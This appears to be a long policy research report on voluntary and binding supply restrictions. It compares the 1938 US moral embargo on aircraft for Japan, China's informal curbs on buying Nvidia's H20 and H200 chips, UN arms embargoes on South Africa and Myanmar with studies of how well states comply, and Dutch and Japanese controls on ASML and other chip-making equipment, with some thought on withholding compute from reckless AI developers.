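Officials had several reasons not to restrict oil sales to Japan. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs* (1941) lists the public's fear of war and the risk that Japan would seize oil in British or Dutch colonies. Other oil-producing countries would not join an embargo unless the United States promised them military help. It was safer to ask companies not to sell aircraft, because losing that supply would annoy Japan without forcing it to choose between retreat and a wider war.

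A compulsory embargo on Japan alone would also have breached the treaty of 1911, which promised Japan the same treatment as other trading partners. Hull did not want to go that far in 1938 anyway. He called cutting off commerce with countries that bombed civilians a "radical departure" from American policy, according to *Air Bombing*, a newspaper report from the end of June that year. In July 1939 he gave six months' notice to end the treaty. According to *Time*, he did so suddenly, one evening after dinner, rather than wait for the Senate to pass a resolution.

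The Export Control Act of 2 July 1940 then let the president prohibit exports of war materials in the interest of national defence. According to *Relations With Japan 1938-1940*, part of a 1943 State Department history, officials refused licences for aviation petrol and most machine tools from August. In September they announced a ban on iron and steel scrap, which Horinouchi called an unfriendly act. The same month the White House (1940) announced that exporters would need licences for aviation-fuel equipment and aircraft plans. Fuel technology had moved from a voluntary request to a legal control in nine months.

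The law had a large loophole because it defined "aviation petrol" as only the very high grade that the American forces used. In *The Export of Petroleum Products to Japan*, a State Department memorandum of 1941, Yost reported that the department had licensed about 9.2 million barrels of petrol for Japan since July 1940, more than twice what Japan had normally imported in a year from all sources before the war. Most of it was good enough for aircraft or needed only simple treatment, and many applicants openly wrote that the Japanese army or navy would use it for flying. Yost recommended a much lower grade threshold. The voluntary request had restricted aircraft sales more effectively than this binding law restricted aircraft fuel, mainly because the government wanted the aircraft sales to stop but was still willing to allow most oil exports.

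### Compliance, supply and conduct

Companies complied with the moral embargo. It covered a small, registered industry, and within seven months the last known hold-out had promised to cooperate. The companies faced no legal penalty for refusing, although they depended on the government in other ways.

It also cut off most of Japan's supply of American aircraft by value, and then almost all of it as the old contracts ran out. It had much less effect on Japan's total supply. Japanese factories built about 4,500 aircraft in 1939, up from roughly 3,200 the year before, and they could still get American metal and fuel. Japan probably lost access to some advanced designs, but its air force was not left short of planes.

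Japan's conduct did not change. In his reply to Horinouchi, Hull listed dozens of attacks on Chinese cities after July 1938, including raids on Chongqing that began in May 1939 and were still going on. He said there had been about 200 reported cases of bombs damaging American property in China. In September 1940 Japan moved troops into French Indochina and allied itself with Germany and Italy.

Stronger pressure was no safer. In September 1940 the American ambassador to Japan, Joseph Grew, warned that a drastic oil embargo would probably lead to a sudden blow by Japanese forces. In July 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets, which in practice ended the oil trade, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Leaving oil out of the request avoided that danger but also gave Japan little reason to stop.

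### China's advice against Nvidia

The Chinese government has recently put similar pressure on its own companies, though to stop buying rather than to stop selling. US export controls had left Nvidia with only weaker chips to sell in China, such as the H20. In 2024 Chinese officials advised companies to prefer domestic chips, apparently with little effect. In April 2025 the US government blocked the H20 too, but it allowed sales again that summer.

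By then China had become the obstacle to sales. In July 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20, and the company denied building any. According to *China's customs agents are told Nvidia's H200 chips not permitted* in The Business Times, the government had informally blocked H20 sales from around August. Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero.

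In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20, and China's response hardened within weeks. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reports that in early January Chinese officials told companies to pause their purchases while officials considered a quota that would require H200 buyers to buy Chinese chips too. On 13 January officials summoned companies again and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. They did not define "necessary", but gave university research as an example.

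That was advice, at least in form, because a company could still argue that it needed the chips. But customs officials also told their agents that week that H200s could not enter the country, so a company that decided it needed them had no legal way to import them. One person familiar with the instructions told Reuters that it was "basically a ban for now". Officials gave no reasons and did not make clear whether the measure was permanent.

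Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, nearly three times what Nvidia had in stock. At about $27,000 each, the chips were worth some $54 billion. Zafar (2026) reported in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* that in July the government was considering allowing about 200,000 chips for companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, less than half of what they had requested. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that the aim was to ease a shortage of training compute temporarily without giving up on self-sufficiency.

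The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August under import licences that officials granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. By November Nvidia had halted H200 shipments to China.

### How much American export controls explain

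The two governments' measures overlapped, but they changed at different times, so their effects can be partly separated.

| Period | US position | Chinese position | Nvidia's sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | H20 allowed, better chips barred | Mild advice to buy Chinese | $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April |
| April to July 2025 | H20 blocked | Little to decide | No H20s in the quarter to July |
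| From August 2025 | H20 allowed under licence | Informal block | About $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October |
| January to May 2026 | H200 allowed with conditions | "Unless necessary", and barred at customs | No H200s |
| August 2026 | H200 allowed with conditions | Import licences case by case | First H200s |

American controls caused the sudden fall in sales in April 2025, but from August 2025 Chinese pressure was the main reason why Nvidia could not sell the chips it was allowed to export. Sales barely recovered after Washington allowed the H20 again, and no H200s arrived in China in the first months of 2026. American conditions, such as a rule that China could receive no more than half as many H200s as US customers, may have put off some buyers, but companies that had ordered two million chips were evidently willing to accept those conditions.

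The controls still explain much of this. The United States has shown that it will cut off supply, which gives China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. China also gives up less by refusing the H200 than it would by refusing Nvidia's newest chips, which it cannot legally buy anyway. It may have been bargaining as well. Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips* quotes Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group, who thought Beijing was holding out for bigger concessions on technology controls before Trump's visit in April.

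Huang's figure of zero also leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies use abroad. American rules limit Chinese companies' access to chips abroad too. Their overseas subsidiaries could not freely buy advanced chips even before new US guidance in 2026, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026). Renting remained possible. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) described Nvidia's November limit on foreign cloud companies as a minimum of 51% of revenue from outside China. Nvidia would hardly need that limit if Chinese companies had lost interest in its chips.

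### What the two cases have in common

Both governments had only a few companies to persuade. Green could write to the entire American aircraft industry in a single mailing, and Chinese officials could call the largest chip buyers to a meeting. The companies also needed their government's goodwill for other things. American companies needed export licences and military orders, for example, and Chinese companies needed permission to import.

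The Chinese request was harder to follow than the American one. American manufacturers gave up one customer and had others waiting, but Chinese companies gave up chips they could not easily replace. Chinese-made chips were good enough to run finished models but much less suitable for training large ones. This probably explains why the American request held for two years without a ban, while the Chinese government had customs officers enforce its advice within a week and then loosened it within months.

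Public opinion also differed. Many Americans already wanted the aircraft sales to stop, so companies earned some credit for complying. The size of the Chinese companies' orders suggests that they would have bought the chips if officials had not intervened.

The aims also differed. The United States wanted to change another country's behavior, whereas China seems mainly to have wanted its own companies to buy Chinese chips. China could achieve that without any change of policy in Washington, and James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market.

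If American officials asked Nvidia not to supply a reckless foreign developer, the request would resemble Hull's in most of these respects. Nvidia needs export licences and, during a shortage, has other buyers. A request to stop supplying an American developer would be weaker, because export licences give officials little hold over domestic sales and President Trump opposes a slowdown. In 1938, by contrast, the aircraft makers knew that the White House, the State Department and much of the public all wanted the same thing.

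## What happens when the United Nations asks states to stop supplying a country?

Some suppliers usually stop, and others take over part of their business. After the UN Security Council asked states in 1963 to stop arming South Africa, the United States and Britain largely did so, but France became the country's main supplier. After the UN General Assembly asked states in 2021 to keep arms out of Myanmar, Singapore stopped most of the sales by companies based there, while sales from Thailand doubled. Neither South Africa's government nor Myanmar's changed course in the years after the request. Statistical studies suggest that most states respect arms embargoes, but the studies mix voluntary embargoes with binding ones.

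### "Calls upon" and "decides"

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states must carry out the decisions of the Security Council, which has 15 members. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, can only make recommendations, except on the UN's own affairs, such as its budget. Therefore, only the Council can impose an international arms embargo, as Besheer (2021) points out in *At UN, States Condemn Myanmar's Junta*.

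The UN Security Council can make recommendations as well as binding decisions, and the verb it uses usually shows which it is making. *Resolution 181* (1963) "solemnly calls upon" all states to stop selling arms to South Africa, while *Resolution 418* (1977) "decides" that all states shall stop.

| | South Africa, 1963 | South Africa, 1977 | Myanmar, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Body | Security Council | Security Council | General Assembly |
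| Verb | "Calls upon" | "Decides" | "Calls upon" |
| Votes for, against and abstaining | 9, 0, 2 | Unanimous | 119, 1, 36 |
| Legal force | Recommendation | Binding on all members | Recommendation |

The two South African texts also differ in their legal basis. Before the Council can order sanctions under Chapter VII of the Charter, it must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. In 1963 it said only that the situation was "seriously disturbing" international peace. In 1977 it cited Chapter VII and found that South Africa's acquisition of arms was a threat to the peace.

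A resolution that "calls upon" states to act can still be binding. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that a resolution's force depends on its wording, the debates that led to it, the Charter articles behind it and the general circumstances. The Court then treated as binding a paragraph about dealings with South Africa over Namibia that began with "calls upon". In the 1977 resolution, the Council required states to stop supplying arms and granting new manufacturing licences, but only called on them to review their existing contracts and licences with a view to ending them.

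Even a binding Security Council resolution is addressed to states, which must then restrain their own companies. American and British statutes from the 1940s let the government do this by executive order when the Council orders sanctions. A recommendation does not trigger those powers, so a government that wants to follow one must use its ordinary licensing laws, which usually cover arms sales but rarely cover the rental of domestic computing power.

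The Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can each veto a resolution. The United States and China would presumably block a binding embargo on their own AI developers, so a UN call to stop supplying one of those developers would probably have to come from the General Assembly. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, does not belong to the UN, so an appeal to "member states" would not formally address it. The Council avoided a similar gap in 1977 by addressing "all States", including non-members.

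### South Africa's suppliers after 1963

Apartheid was South Africa's system of racial segregation and white minority rule. In 1963, 32 African states brought it before the Security Council, which noted that South Africa was building up its arms and using some of them to enforce its racial policies. On 7 August the Council asked all states to stop selling and shipping arms, ammunition and military vehicles to the country. According to SIPRI's *Non-mandatory UN arms embargo on South Africa*, this was the first voluntary arms embargo the Council had agreed.

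Britain and France abstained. A permanent member that abstains lets a resolution pass without promising anything, and both countries' arms industries sold to South Africa.

A few days before the vote, the United States had told the Council that it would stop its arms sales by the end of the year. It exempted existing contracts and kept the right to reconsider if the common defence required it.

Britain followed 15 months later. On 17 November 1964 the new Labour prime minister, Harold Wilson, announced that Britain would accept no new contracts but would fulfil the Ministry of Defence's outstanding commitments, according to South African History Online's *British Prime Minister Wilson announces arms embargo on South Africa*. He put an order for 16 Buccaneer bombers under review, and Britain eventually delivered them. Asked in Parliament in 1969 about aircraft that Britain made jointly with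 France, a minister replied that the government would take the embargo into account, according to Hansard's *South Africa Military Aircraft*. The Conservatives returned to power in 1970 and sold South Africa naval helicopters, saying that an older defence agreement obliged them to.

France used the opportunity to expand its sales. According to Moukambi's *Relations between South Africa and France with special reference to military matters*, President Charles de Gaulle decided to fill the gap that Britain and the United States had left, and by 1964 France was South Africa's most important supplier. De Gaulle wanted uranium for France's nuclear programme, which had been short of North American uranium since 1957, and he wanted to reduce French military dependence on the United States. Apartheid was an electoral issue in Britain and the United States but not yet in France, so the decision did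 him little political harm at home.

French officials argued that France had to honour contracts it had already signed. They also argued that the embargo concerned weapons a government could use against its own population, so France could still sell fighters and submarines, which served only for external defence. The preamble of the 1963 resolution gave this second argument some support, because it expressed concern about arms that served South Africa's racial policies. But the request itself covered arms in general, with no exception for external defence. France also supplied helicopters and designs for armoured cars, which were well suited to internal policing, and did not promise to restrict those until 1970.

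The Council tried to close the gaps. In December 1963 it extended the request to equipment and materials for making and maintaining arms in South Africa. In July 1970 it called on states to apply the embargo unconditionally, but it was still voluntary, and Britain, France and the United States abstained.

Less than a year later, South Africa's state arms corporation agreed with a French aviation company to build Mirage III and F-1 fighters in South Africa. The UN Special Committee on Apartheid had already warned the Council that breaches would defeat the purpose of the embargo unless states stopped them. It raised the deal with the French government but could do little beyond writing letters, because France had broken no legal duty.

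The Mirage deal damaged the embargo more than a sale of finished aircraft would have, because it helped South Africa learn to make its own. The country had set up an Armaments Production Board in 1964, and nearly 1,000 private companies were soon involved in arms production. Moukambi argues that by the mid-1970s this industry, built with French help, was well established and enabled South Africa to launch military campaigns against its neighbours, beginning in Angola in late 1975.

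South Africa also stocked up on foreign weapons before the binding embargo. Dunne et al. (2019) report that its military spending rose from just under 2.5% of national income in 1972 to 5.3% in 1977, partly because of these large purchases. Japan had similarly stocked up on American scrap metal while the US government debated whether to restrict it.

### The binding embargo of 1977

By 1977 a voluntary embargo was much harder to defend. South African police had killed hundreds of people during the Soweto uprising of 1976, and the activist Steve Biko died in police custody in September 1977. On 4 November the UN Security Council, including France, voted unanimously for a mandatory embargo.

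The new embargo was broader than the old one. It covered spare parts, police equipment and new manufacturing licences, and it banned cooperation on nuclear weapons. The Council also set up a committee to monitor it. France cancelled the delivery of two submarines and two corvettes that its shipyards had been building for South Africa, although it had previously insisted on selling such weapons for external defence.

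However, the legal duty does not fully explain that change. France had already announced a partial embargo in 1975, when it stopped taking new orders for land and air weapons. The events of 1976 and 1977 would have made further sales embarrassing with or without a legal duty.

Evasion continued after 1977. Landgren (1989), in *Embargo Disimplemented*, describes how a "desperate buyer and eager suppliers" bent the rules or got round them in advance, and names France, West Germany, Israel, Italy, Britain and the United States as sources of military technology. In one case, a company run by the Canadian engineer Gerald Bull shipped tens of thousands of artillery shells from North America, and Bull went to prison for it. Under a voluntary embargo, a government could not have prosecuted him for ignoring the UN, though it might have prosecuted him under its ordinary export laws.

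SIPRI notes that in 1984 the Council also asked states to stop buying South African arms, but did not make this mandatory. In 1986 it widened the embargo to components that travelled through third parties and to some civilian goods with military uses, such as four-wheel-drive vehicles. It ended the embargo in May 1994, after South Africa's first multi-party elections.

The binding embargo hurt most where South Africa could not make the product itself. It could not get new Mirages to replace those it lost over Angola, so it rebuilt old airframes with Israeli help. By the late 1980s, its pilots faced newer Soviet-built fighters. By contrast, South Africa made artillery and armoured vehicles well enough to export them.

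Comparing the two periods suggests that legal obligation mattered, but mainly for France, which had refused to cooperate voluntarily. The United States and Britain had cut most of their sales without being legally required to. As long as France sold modern fighter aircraft, the other two mostly just lost business by holding back.

### The voluntary oil embargo

In 1963, the General Assembly also began urging states to withhold oil from South Africa. Few exporters responded until the Arab producers joined in 1973. Iran, which by then supplied most of South Africa's crude, stopped after its revolution in 1979. The Security Council never made the oil embargo binding.

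South Africa kept getting oil, but at a higher price. It paid middlemen extra for secret cargoes, stored large reserves in disused coal mines and built expensive plants to turn coal into fuel. In 1986 President P. W. Botha said that the country had paid 22 billion rand more for oil between 1973 and 1984 than it normally would have, or about 2 billion rand a year. The Shipping Research Bureau, a Dutch campaign group that tracked tankers, put the cost at roughly 2 billion dollars a year in the 1980s. Neither source was neutral, and the cost of the embargo is hard to separate from the worldwide rise in oil prices. But both figures imply that a voluntary embargo can be expensive for its target even when some suppliers evade it.

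### The Assembly's call on Myanmar

Myanmar's armed forces overthrew the elected government on 1 February 2021 and killed hundreds of protesters in the following months. On 18 June the General Assembly called on all member states to prevent the flow of arms into the country. Agence France-Presse's *UN calls for member states to 'prevent the flow of arms'* (2021) describes this as a rare step, but says the Assembly stopped short of calling for a global arms embargo.

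The text passed with 119 states in favour and only Belarus against, but 36 states abstained and 37 did not vote, so more than a third of the UN's 193 members did not support it. The most important abstentions came from China, India and Russia, which together supplied more than 80% of Myanmar's major weapons, according to *UN Adopts Nonbinding Arms Embargo On Myanmar* (Abramson, 2021). Abramson took the abstentions of China and Russia as a sign that the Security Council would not adopt a binding embargo. The Council did pass a resolution on Myanmar in December 2022, but it contained no embargo.

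A state that abstained did not necessarily want to sell arms. Bangladesh abstained because the text did too little for the Rohingya, a persecuted minority from Myanmar, a million of whom are refugees in Bangladesh. Thailand abstained because the Assembly had not reached a consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Reappoints Secretary-General to Second Five-Year Term*. Other states objected on principle to resolutions about a single country. Radio Free Asia's *UN Assembly Adopts Resolution to 'Prevent Flow of Arms' Into Myanmar* lists Brunei, Cambodia and Laos as the other abstainers among Myanmar's fellow members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

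The UN had no body to enforce the call, but Tom Andrews, its Special Rapporteur on human rights in Myanmar, could investigate and publish reports. Special Rapporteurs are unpaid independent experts. In May 2023 Andrews reported that Myanmar's military had imported at least $1 billion in arms, parts and raw materials for weapons since the coup. The table combines the votes of June 2021 with his figures from UN News' *UN rights expert exposes $1 billion 'death trade' in arms* and Andrews (2025), *Remarks by Tom Andrews*.

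| Source of the supplies | Value, February 2021 to December 2022 | Vote in the Assembly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | $406 million | Abstained |
| China | $267 million | Abstained |
| Singapore | $254 million | For |
| India | $51 million | Abstained |
| Thailand | $28 million | Abstained |

Three-quarters of the supplies came from countries that had abstained. The other quarter came from Singapore, which had voted for the resolution and already had a policy against arms transfers to Myanmar. The sellers in Singapore were dozens of private traders, and Andrews found no evidence that the government was involved in the trade or knew of it. In Russia and China, much of the trade came from state-owned companies, so those governments almost certainly knew of it.

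Myanmar accounts for less than 1% of global arms imports. Russia and China would therefore have lost little revenue by stopping sales to it, which suggests that they had mainly political reasons to continue.

### Suppliers that stopped

Publicity affected some suppliers more than the Assembly's vote did. After Andrews named Serbia as a supplier in a 2022 report, its government promised to halt sales and did so. The US State Department used the same method in 1939, when it publicly named United Aircraft as the last company still selling to Japan.

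Serbia belongs to the Arms Trade Treaty, so its decision to stop selling was not purely an act of goodwill. Members may not transfer weapons if they know that the buyer would use them for war crimes or crimes against humanity, and Andrews argues that they should have stopped selling to Myanmar's military as early as 2017. China has had the same legal duty since it joined in 2020, but it kept selling while Serbia stopped completely.

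Singapore responded most thoroughly. Its government investigated the companies Andrews had identified, and over the following year weapons and related supplies from Singapore fell from about $110 million to about $10 million. Payments for such supplies through Singaporean banks fell from $260 million to about $40 million, according to The Diplomat.

The Assembly's call was voluntary for Singapore, but Singapore's government could back it up by searching traders' records and prosecuting them. Before the investigation, $254 million of supplies had left Singapore despite its vote and official policy.

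### How much did Thailand replace?

Over the same period, supplies from companies in Thailand rose from about $60 million to between $120 million and $130 million. Some of these directly replaced supplies from Singapore. The Diplomat reports that Myanmar's military had previously got spare parts for its Mi-17 and Mi-35 helicopters and K-8W light attack aircraft through Singapore-based companies, and now got them through Thailand.

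The replacement fraction *f*, the share of withheld supply that others make up, is therefore

*f* = Thailand's increase ÷ Singapore's decrease = $60–70 million ÷ $100 million = 60–70%

The military's purchases through the formal banking system totaled $377 million in the year to March 2023. Singapore's $100 million cut was 27% of that. With 60 to 70% of the cut replaced, total supply would have fallen by 8 to 11%.

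The actual reduction was much larger, with purchases falling 33% to $253 million. The second-to-last row of the table shows the total minus the three countries.

| Source | Year to March 2023 | Year to March 2024 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | $110 million | $10 million | –$100 million |
| China | $140 million | $80 million | –$60 million |
| Thailand | $60 million | $120–130 million | +$60–70 million |
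| All others | $67 million | $33–43 million | –$24–34 million |
| Total | $377 million | $253 million | –$124 million |

Singapore's cut, net of Thailand's increase, accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the fall. Lower sales from China account for about half. The Diplomat attributes the overall decline mainly to Western sanctions on Myanmar's state-owned banks. Those sanctions were legally binding, and the United States tightened them in 2023.

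The fraction could be too high, because some of Thailand's new business may have replaced Chinese goods or met new demand. It could also be too low if traders in other countries took over some of Singapore's old business. The fraction is also measured in dollars, so if the new middlemen charged more for the same helicopter parts, the military received fewer parts than the figures suggest.

The biggest gap in Andrews's annual totals is that they cover only payments through the formal banking system. Russia had supplied $406 million in less than two years, yet all countries outside the top three together account for only $67 million in the year to March 2023. Much of the Russian trade probably did not pass through the banks that Andrews examined, since a collapse in Russian sales seems unlikely. Some of the apparent fall in later purchases may also reflect a move to other ways of paying.

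Banks replaced one another much as the traders did. After the United States sanctioned one of Myanmar's state banks, Kasikornbank, Thailand's second-largest bank, stopped dealing with it, and military purchases through Kasikornbank fell from $35 million to $5 million. Over the same period, purchases through another Thai bank, Siam Commercial Bank, rose from $5 million to more than $100 million. The junta moved most of its banking to another of Myanmar's state banks, which no foreign government had sanctioned.

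UN News' *Rights expert urges banks to stop financing Myanmar junta weapons trade* quotes Andrews urging Thailand to follow Singapore's example. If Thailand had also cut its supplies by 90%, and no other country had stepped in, purchases would have fallen to about $136 million, 64% below the starting point. The second country to act would have reduced purchases by far more than the first, as in the example of four compute suppliers.

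In mid-2024 UN News reported that the Myanmar military's air strikes on civilian targets had increased fivefold in six months, while it was losing territory to resistance forces. Andrews thinks the military turned to air power because it was losing on the ground. This would explain why he wants the Arms Trade Treaty to cover jet fuel and the treaty's members to control private brokers more strictly.

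### Do states comply with arms embargoes?

Two cases cannot show how states usually behave, and the statistical studies appear to contradict each other. *Arming the Embargoed* (Moore, 2010) concludes that arms exporters have systematically violated nearly every international arms embargo. *Stopping the legal flow of weapons* (Erickson, 2013) concludes that embargoes restrain the exports of the states that impose them, despite the money those states could earn and the lack of formal penalties.

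Moore found that dependence on arms imports and the similarity of the two countries' alliances best predicted the likelihood and size of violations, so he concluded that political interests matter more than economic ones. France's sales to South Africa fit this finding fairly well, since de Gaulle wanted uranium and independence from Washington as well as export revenue.

Erickson studied 22 leading suppliers and 189 possible recipients from 1981 to 2004. For each pair of countries in each year, she tested whether the supplier sold fewer arms when it was supposed to be observing an embargo. Without an embargo, about 33% of these yearly pairs had a recorded transfer of small arms, such as rifles and machine guns. With other factors held constant, an embargo lowered the probability of a transfer by 6.4 percentage points. A full embargo had a larger effect than a partial one.

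Sales of major weapons, such as aircraft and ships, also fell throughout the period. Full embargoes had a clear effect on small arms sales only from about 1995. Erickson points out that governments had paid little attention to the small arms trade before then.

Brzoska (2009) estimated that embargoed countries' arms imports fell by 39%. Baronchelli, Caruso and Ricciuti (2022), in *Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons*, examined 9,275 pairs of trading countries from 1990 to 2017 and found that embargoes reduced small arms exports to the target by 33%.

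Baronchelli and colleagues found that European Union embargoes reduced the trade by 37%, while UN embargoes had no statistically significant effect. They had expected EU embargoes to work better, because the EU is a small group of fairly similar countries with a common trade policy. The UN result is too imprecise to show that its embargoes failed. The central estimate is a fall of about 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 44% to a rise of 10%. For military small arms alone, they estimate a fall of 27%, which is weakly significant.

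The study's data also include only the years in which two countries traded. A supplier that stopped completely would drop out of the data instead of counting as having complied, so the study may understate compliance.

Arms may also reach the target through its neighbours. Bove and Böhmelt compared the neighbours of states at war under a mandatory embargo with the neighbours of states at war without one. Direct sales to the embargoed states fell, but their neighbours' imports of major weapons rose by more than 70%. Some suppliers sold less to the target and more to its neighbours. This pattern is consistent with smuggling, but the neighbours could have been arming themselves out of fear, and Bove and Böhmelt say they have no firm proof of smuggling. Baronchelli and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small arms and did not find it.

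### Reconciling the findings

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things. Moore's conclusion is about embargoes, and a single exporter can violate one. Erickson's is about suppliers, most of which can comply with an embargo even while one of them breaks it. Baronchelli and colleagues even cite Moore for the finding that most exporters comply with UN embargoes. Brzoska measured what the target received from all suppliers.

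Suppose a country buys $10 million of arms a year from each of ten suppliers. After an embargo, nine of them stop, and the tenth increases its sales to $61 million.

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Did anyone violate the embargo? | Yes |
| How many suppliers complied? | 90% |
| How far did the target's imports fall? | 39%, from $100 million to $61 million |
| How much of the withheld supply did the tenth supplier replace? | 57%, or $51 million of $90 million |

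Moore, Erickson and Brzoska could all be right about the same embargo. The fall in imports is the most useful figure for someone who wants to restrain a target, and it depends heavily on the capacity of the suppliers that refuse to cooperate. France could build modern fighters, so it could undermine much of the voluntary embargo on South Africa by itself. Serbia's withdrawal made little difference to Myanmar's military while Russia and China kept selling.

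The studies also cover different kinds of trade. Erickson counted only transfers that governments had authorised, so her results exclude smuggling. A state could look compliant in her data while its private brokers supplied the target, as traders in Singapore did.

Another difficulty is that states choose which countries to embargo. They may avoid restricting an ally or a major customer and readily embargo a country to which they sell very little, so part of the apparent effect could come from relationships that were already weak. Baronchelli and colleagues ran further tests to deal with this problem, but it is hard to remove completely.

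The studies provide the least evidence on whether states comply with voluntary embargoes. Erickson's data combine formal voluntary and mandatory embargoes adopted by the UN, the EU, other organisations and single states. Moore also pools voluntary UN embargoes with binding ones, as do Baronchelli and colleagues, while Bove and Böhmelt exclude voluntary ones. A pooled average could show a substantial fall in exports even if states obeyed every mandatory embargo and ignored every voluntary one.

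Erickson shows that states often comply with embargoes even though no international body would punish them for a violation. Many of those states, however, had accepted a legal duty, and most would have enforced the embargo on their own companies through export licences. Her results are therefore encouraging about governments that have committed themselves to an embargo, but are much weaker evidence about governments that have only been asked to stop supplying, such as France in 1963 or Thailand in 2021.

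Voluntary and binding embargoes on the same target are hard to compare because the UN has imposed only five voluntary ones, and it usually makes an embargo binding after some outrage that would have changed suppliers' behaviour anyway. South Africa offers the longest comparison, with 14 years of voluntary restraint and more than 16 of binding restraint. Its case suggests that a voluntary call can persuade governments already under pressure at home, and that a binding rule is most useful against the one or two suppliers that would profit from everyone else's restraint.

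## How have chip-producing and chip-hosting countries responded to requests?

When the United States has asked other governments to keep chips or chip-making machines from China, they have mostly agreed, at least in part. The Netherlands has not let ASML ship an EUV machine to China since American officials first objected in 2018, and in 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted some older equipment too. Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have tightened their control over American chips, but they depend on the United States for those chips and had more to lose by refusing. These requests all concerned China, and none was for withholding compute from a developer because its AI was unsafe.

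### The ASML licence

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. The US government wanted to stop the sale but could not legally do so, because its rules covered a foreign-made machine only if American parts made up more than 25% of the machine's value. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, the Commerce Department audited ASML's machine and found that it fell short of that threshold.

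American officials therefore had to persuade the Dutch. They held at least four rounds of talks, some between defence officials. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale in June 2019. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received an intelligence report on what could happen if China acquired the technology.

The Dutch government could block the export without passing a law, announcing a ban or accusing China of anything, because ASML needed a licence to ship the machine to China. ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the government did not renew it. In January 2020 ASML was still waiting for an answer to a new application, and the government would not discuss the case. The American ambassador confirmed that month that there had been pressure to refuse the licence, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure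 to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

The audit that Reuters describes makes it unlikely that US rules of 2019 stopped the sale, although Fortune (2024) credits them with doing so. The Commerce Department considered lowering the 25% threshold, but Reuters first reported this in November 2019, months after the licence lapsed. The Dutch may have expected such a step, and they had other reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, but this is still the clearest case of a government withholding chip technology mainly because another government asked.

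Granting the request also cost ASML little. The machine was worth about 1% of ASML's sales in 2019, and the company expected its Chinese sales to grow the next year anyway because it could still ship older models.

The refusal has lasted. *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia) reports that American officials were concerned in June 2026 that an EUV machine might have reached China, but that ASML denied shipping one. The most advanced models are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons, so they are much harder to divert than chips.

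### The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of advanced chip-making equipment to China. Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken over some of that business, so American officials asked both governments to adopt similar limits.

This request was harder to grant because neither government yet required export licences for the machines it covered. The most important were ASML's better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use longer-wavelength light than EUV machines and print coarser circuits. The Dutch minister told parliament on 8 March 2023 about the planned rules. They came into force on 1 September, according to the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

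Japan announced at the end of March that about ten companies, including Tokyo Electron, would need licences for 23 types of equipment. The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* reports that this followed months of American lobbying, but the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that Japan was not coordinating with the United States and that the measure was not a ban. The rules applied a stricter procedure to about 160 destinations, rather than to China alone, and exempted 42 others, according to Toh and Ogura's *Japan joins the US and Europe in chipmaking curbs on China*. Unlike the American rules, they left buyers free to re-export equipment that had left Japan under a licence, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

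Both governments presented the rules as their own, which let them do much of what Washington wanted without seeming to take orders. They were still under pressure, because the United States had already applied its export law to some chips made abroad with American technology and could have done the same to foreign machines. The neutral wording also did not prevent retaliation. In July 2023 China announced controls on gallium and germanium, two metals that chip makers use, according to TechHQ's *Japan gets into bed with US in chip row* (2023).

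The Dutch government has since expanded its rules in small steps, adding more DUV machines in September 2024 and some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. ASML did not expect the second change to affect its business, according to Reuters' *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment*.

### Sales of older machines

Chinese chip makers that could not get EUV machines bought DUV machines instead. China accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. ASML's total equipment sales grew from about €15 billion to €22 billion over the same period, so those to China rose nearly fourfold, from roughly €2.3 billion to €8.7 billion.

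Some of China's equipment purchases were probably stockpiling. Nearly six months passed between the minister's letter to parliament and the start of the Dutch rules, and China's share of ASML's equipment sales reached 46% in the quarter when the rules took effect. Its share of ASML's revenue fell to 19% in the first nine months of 2026.

By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. SMIC can use them to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950 by printing a layer in several passes. Industry insiders quoted by Hindustan Times estimate that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work when made this way, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC needs twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese companies cannot make their circuits any smaller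 with the tools they have.

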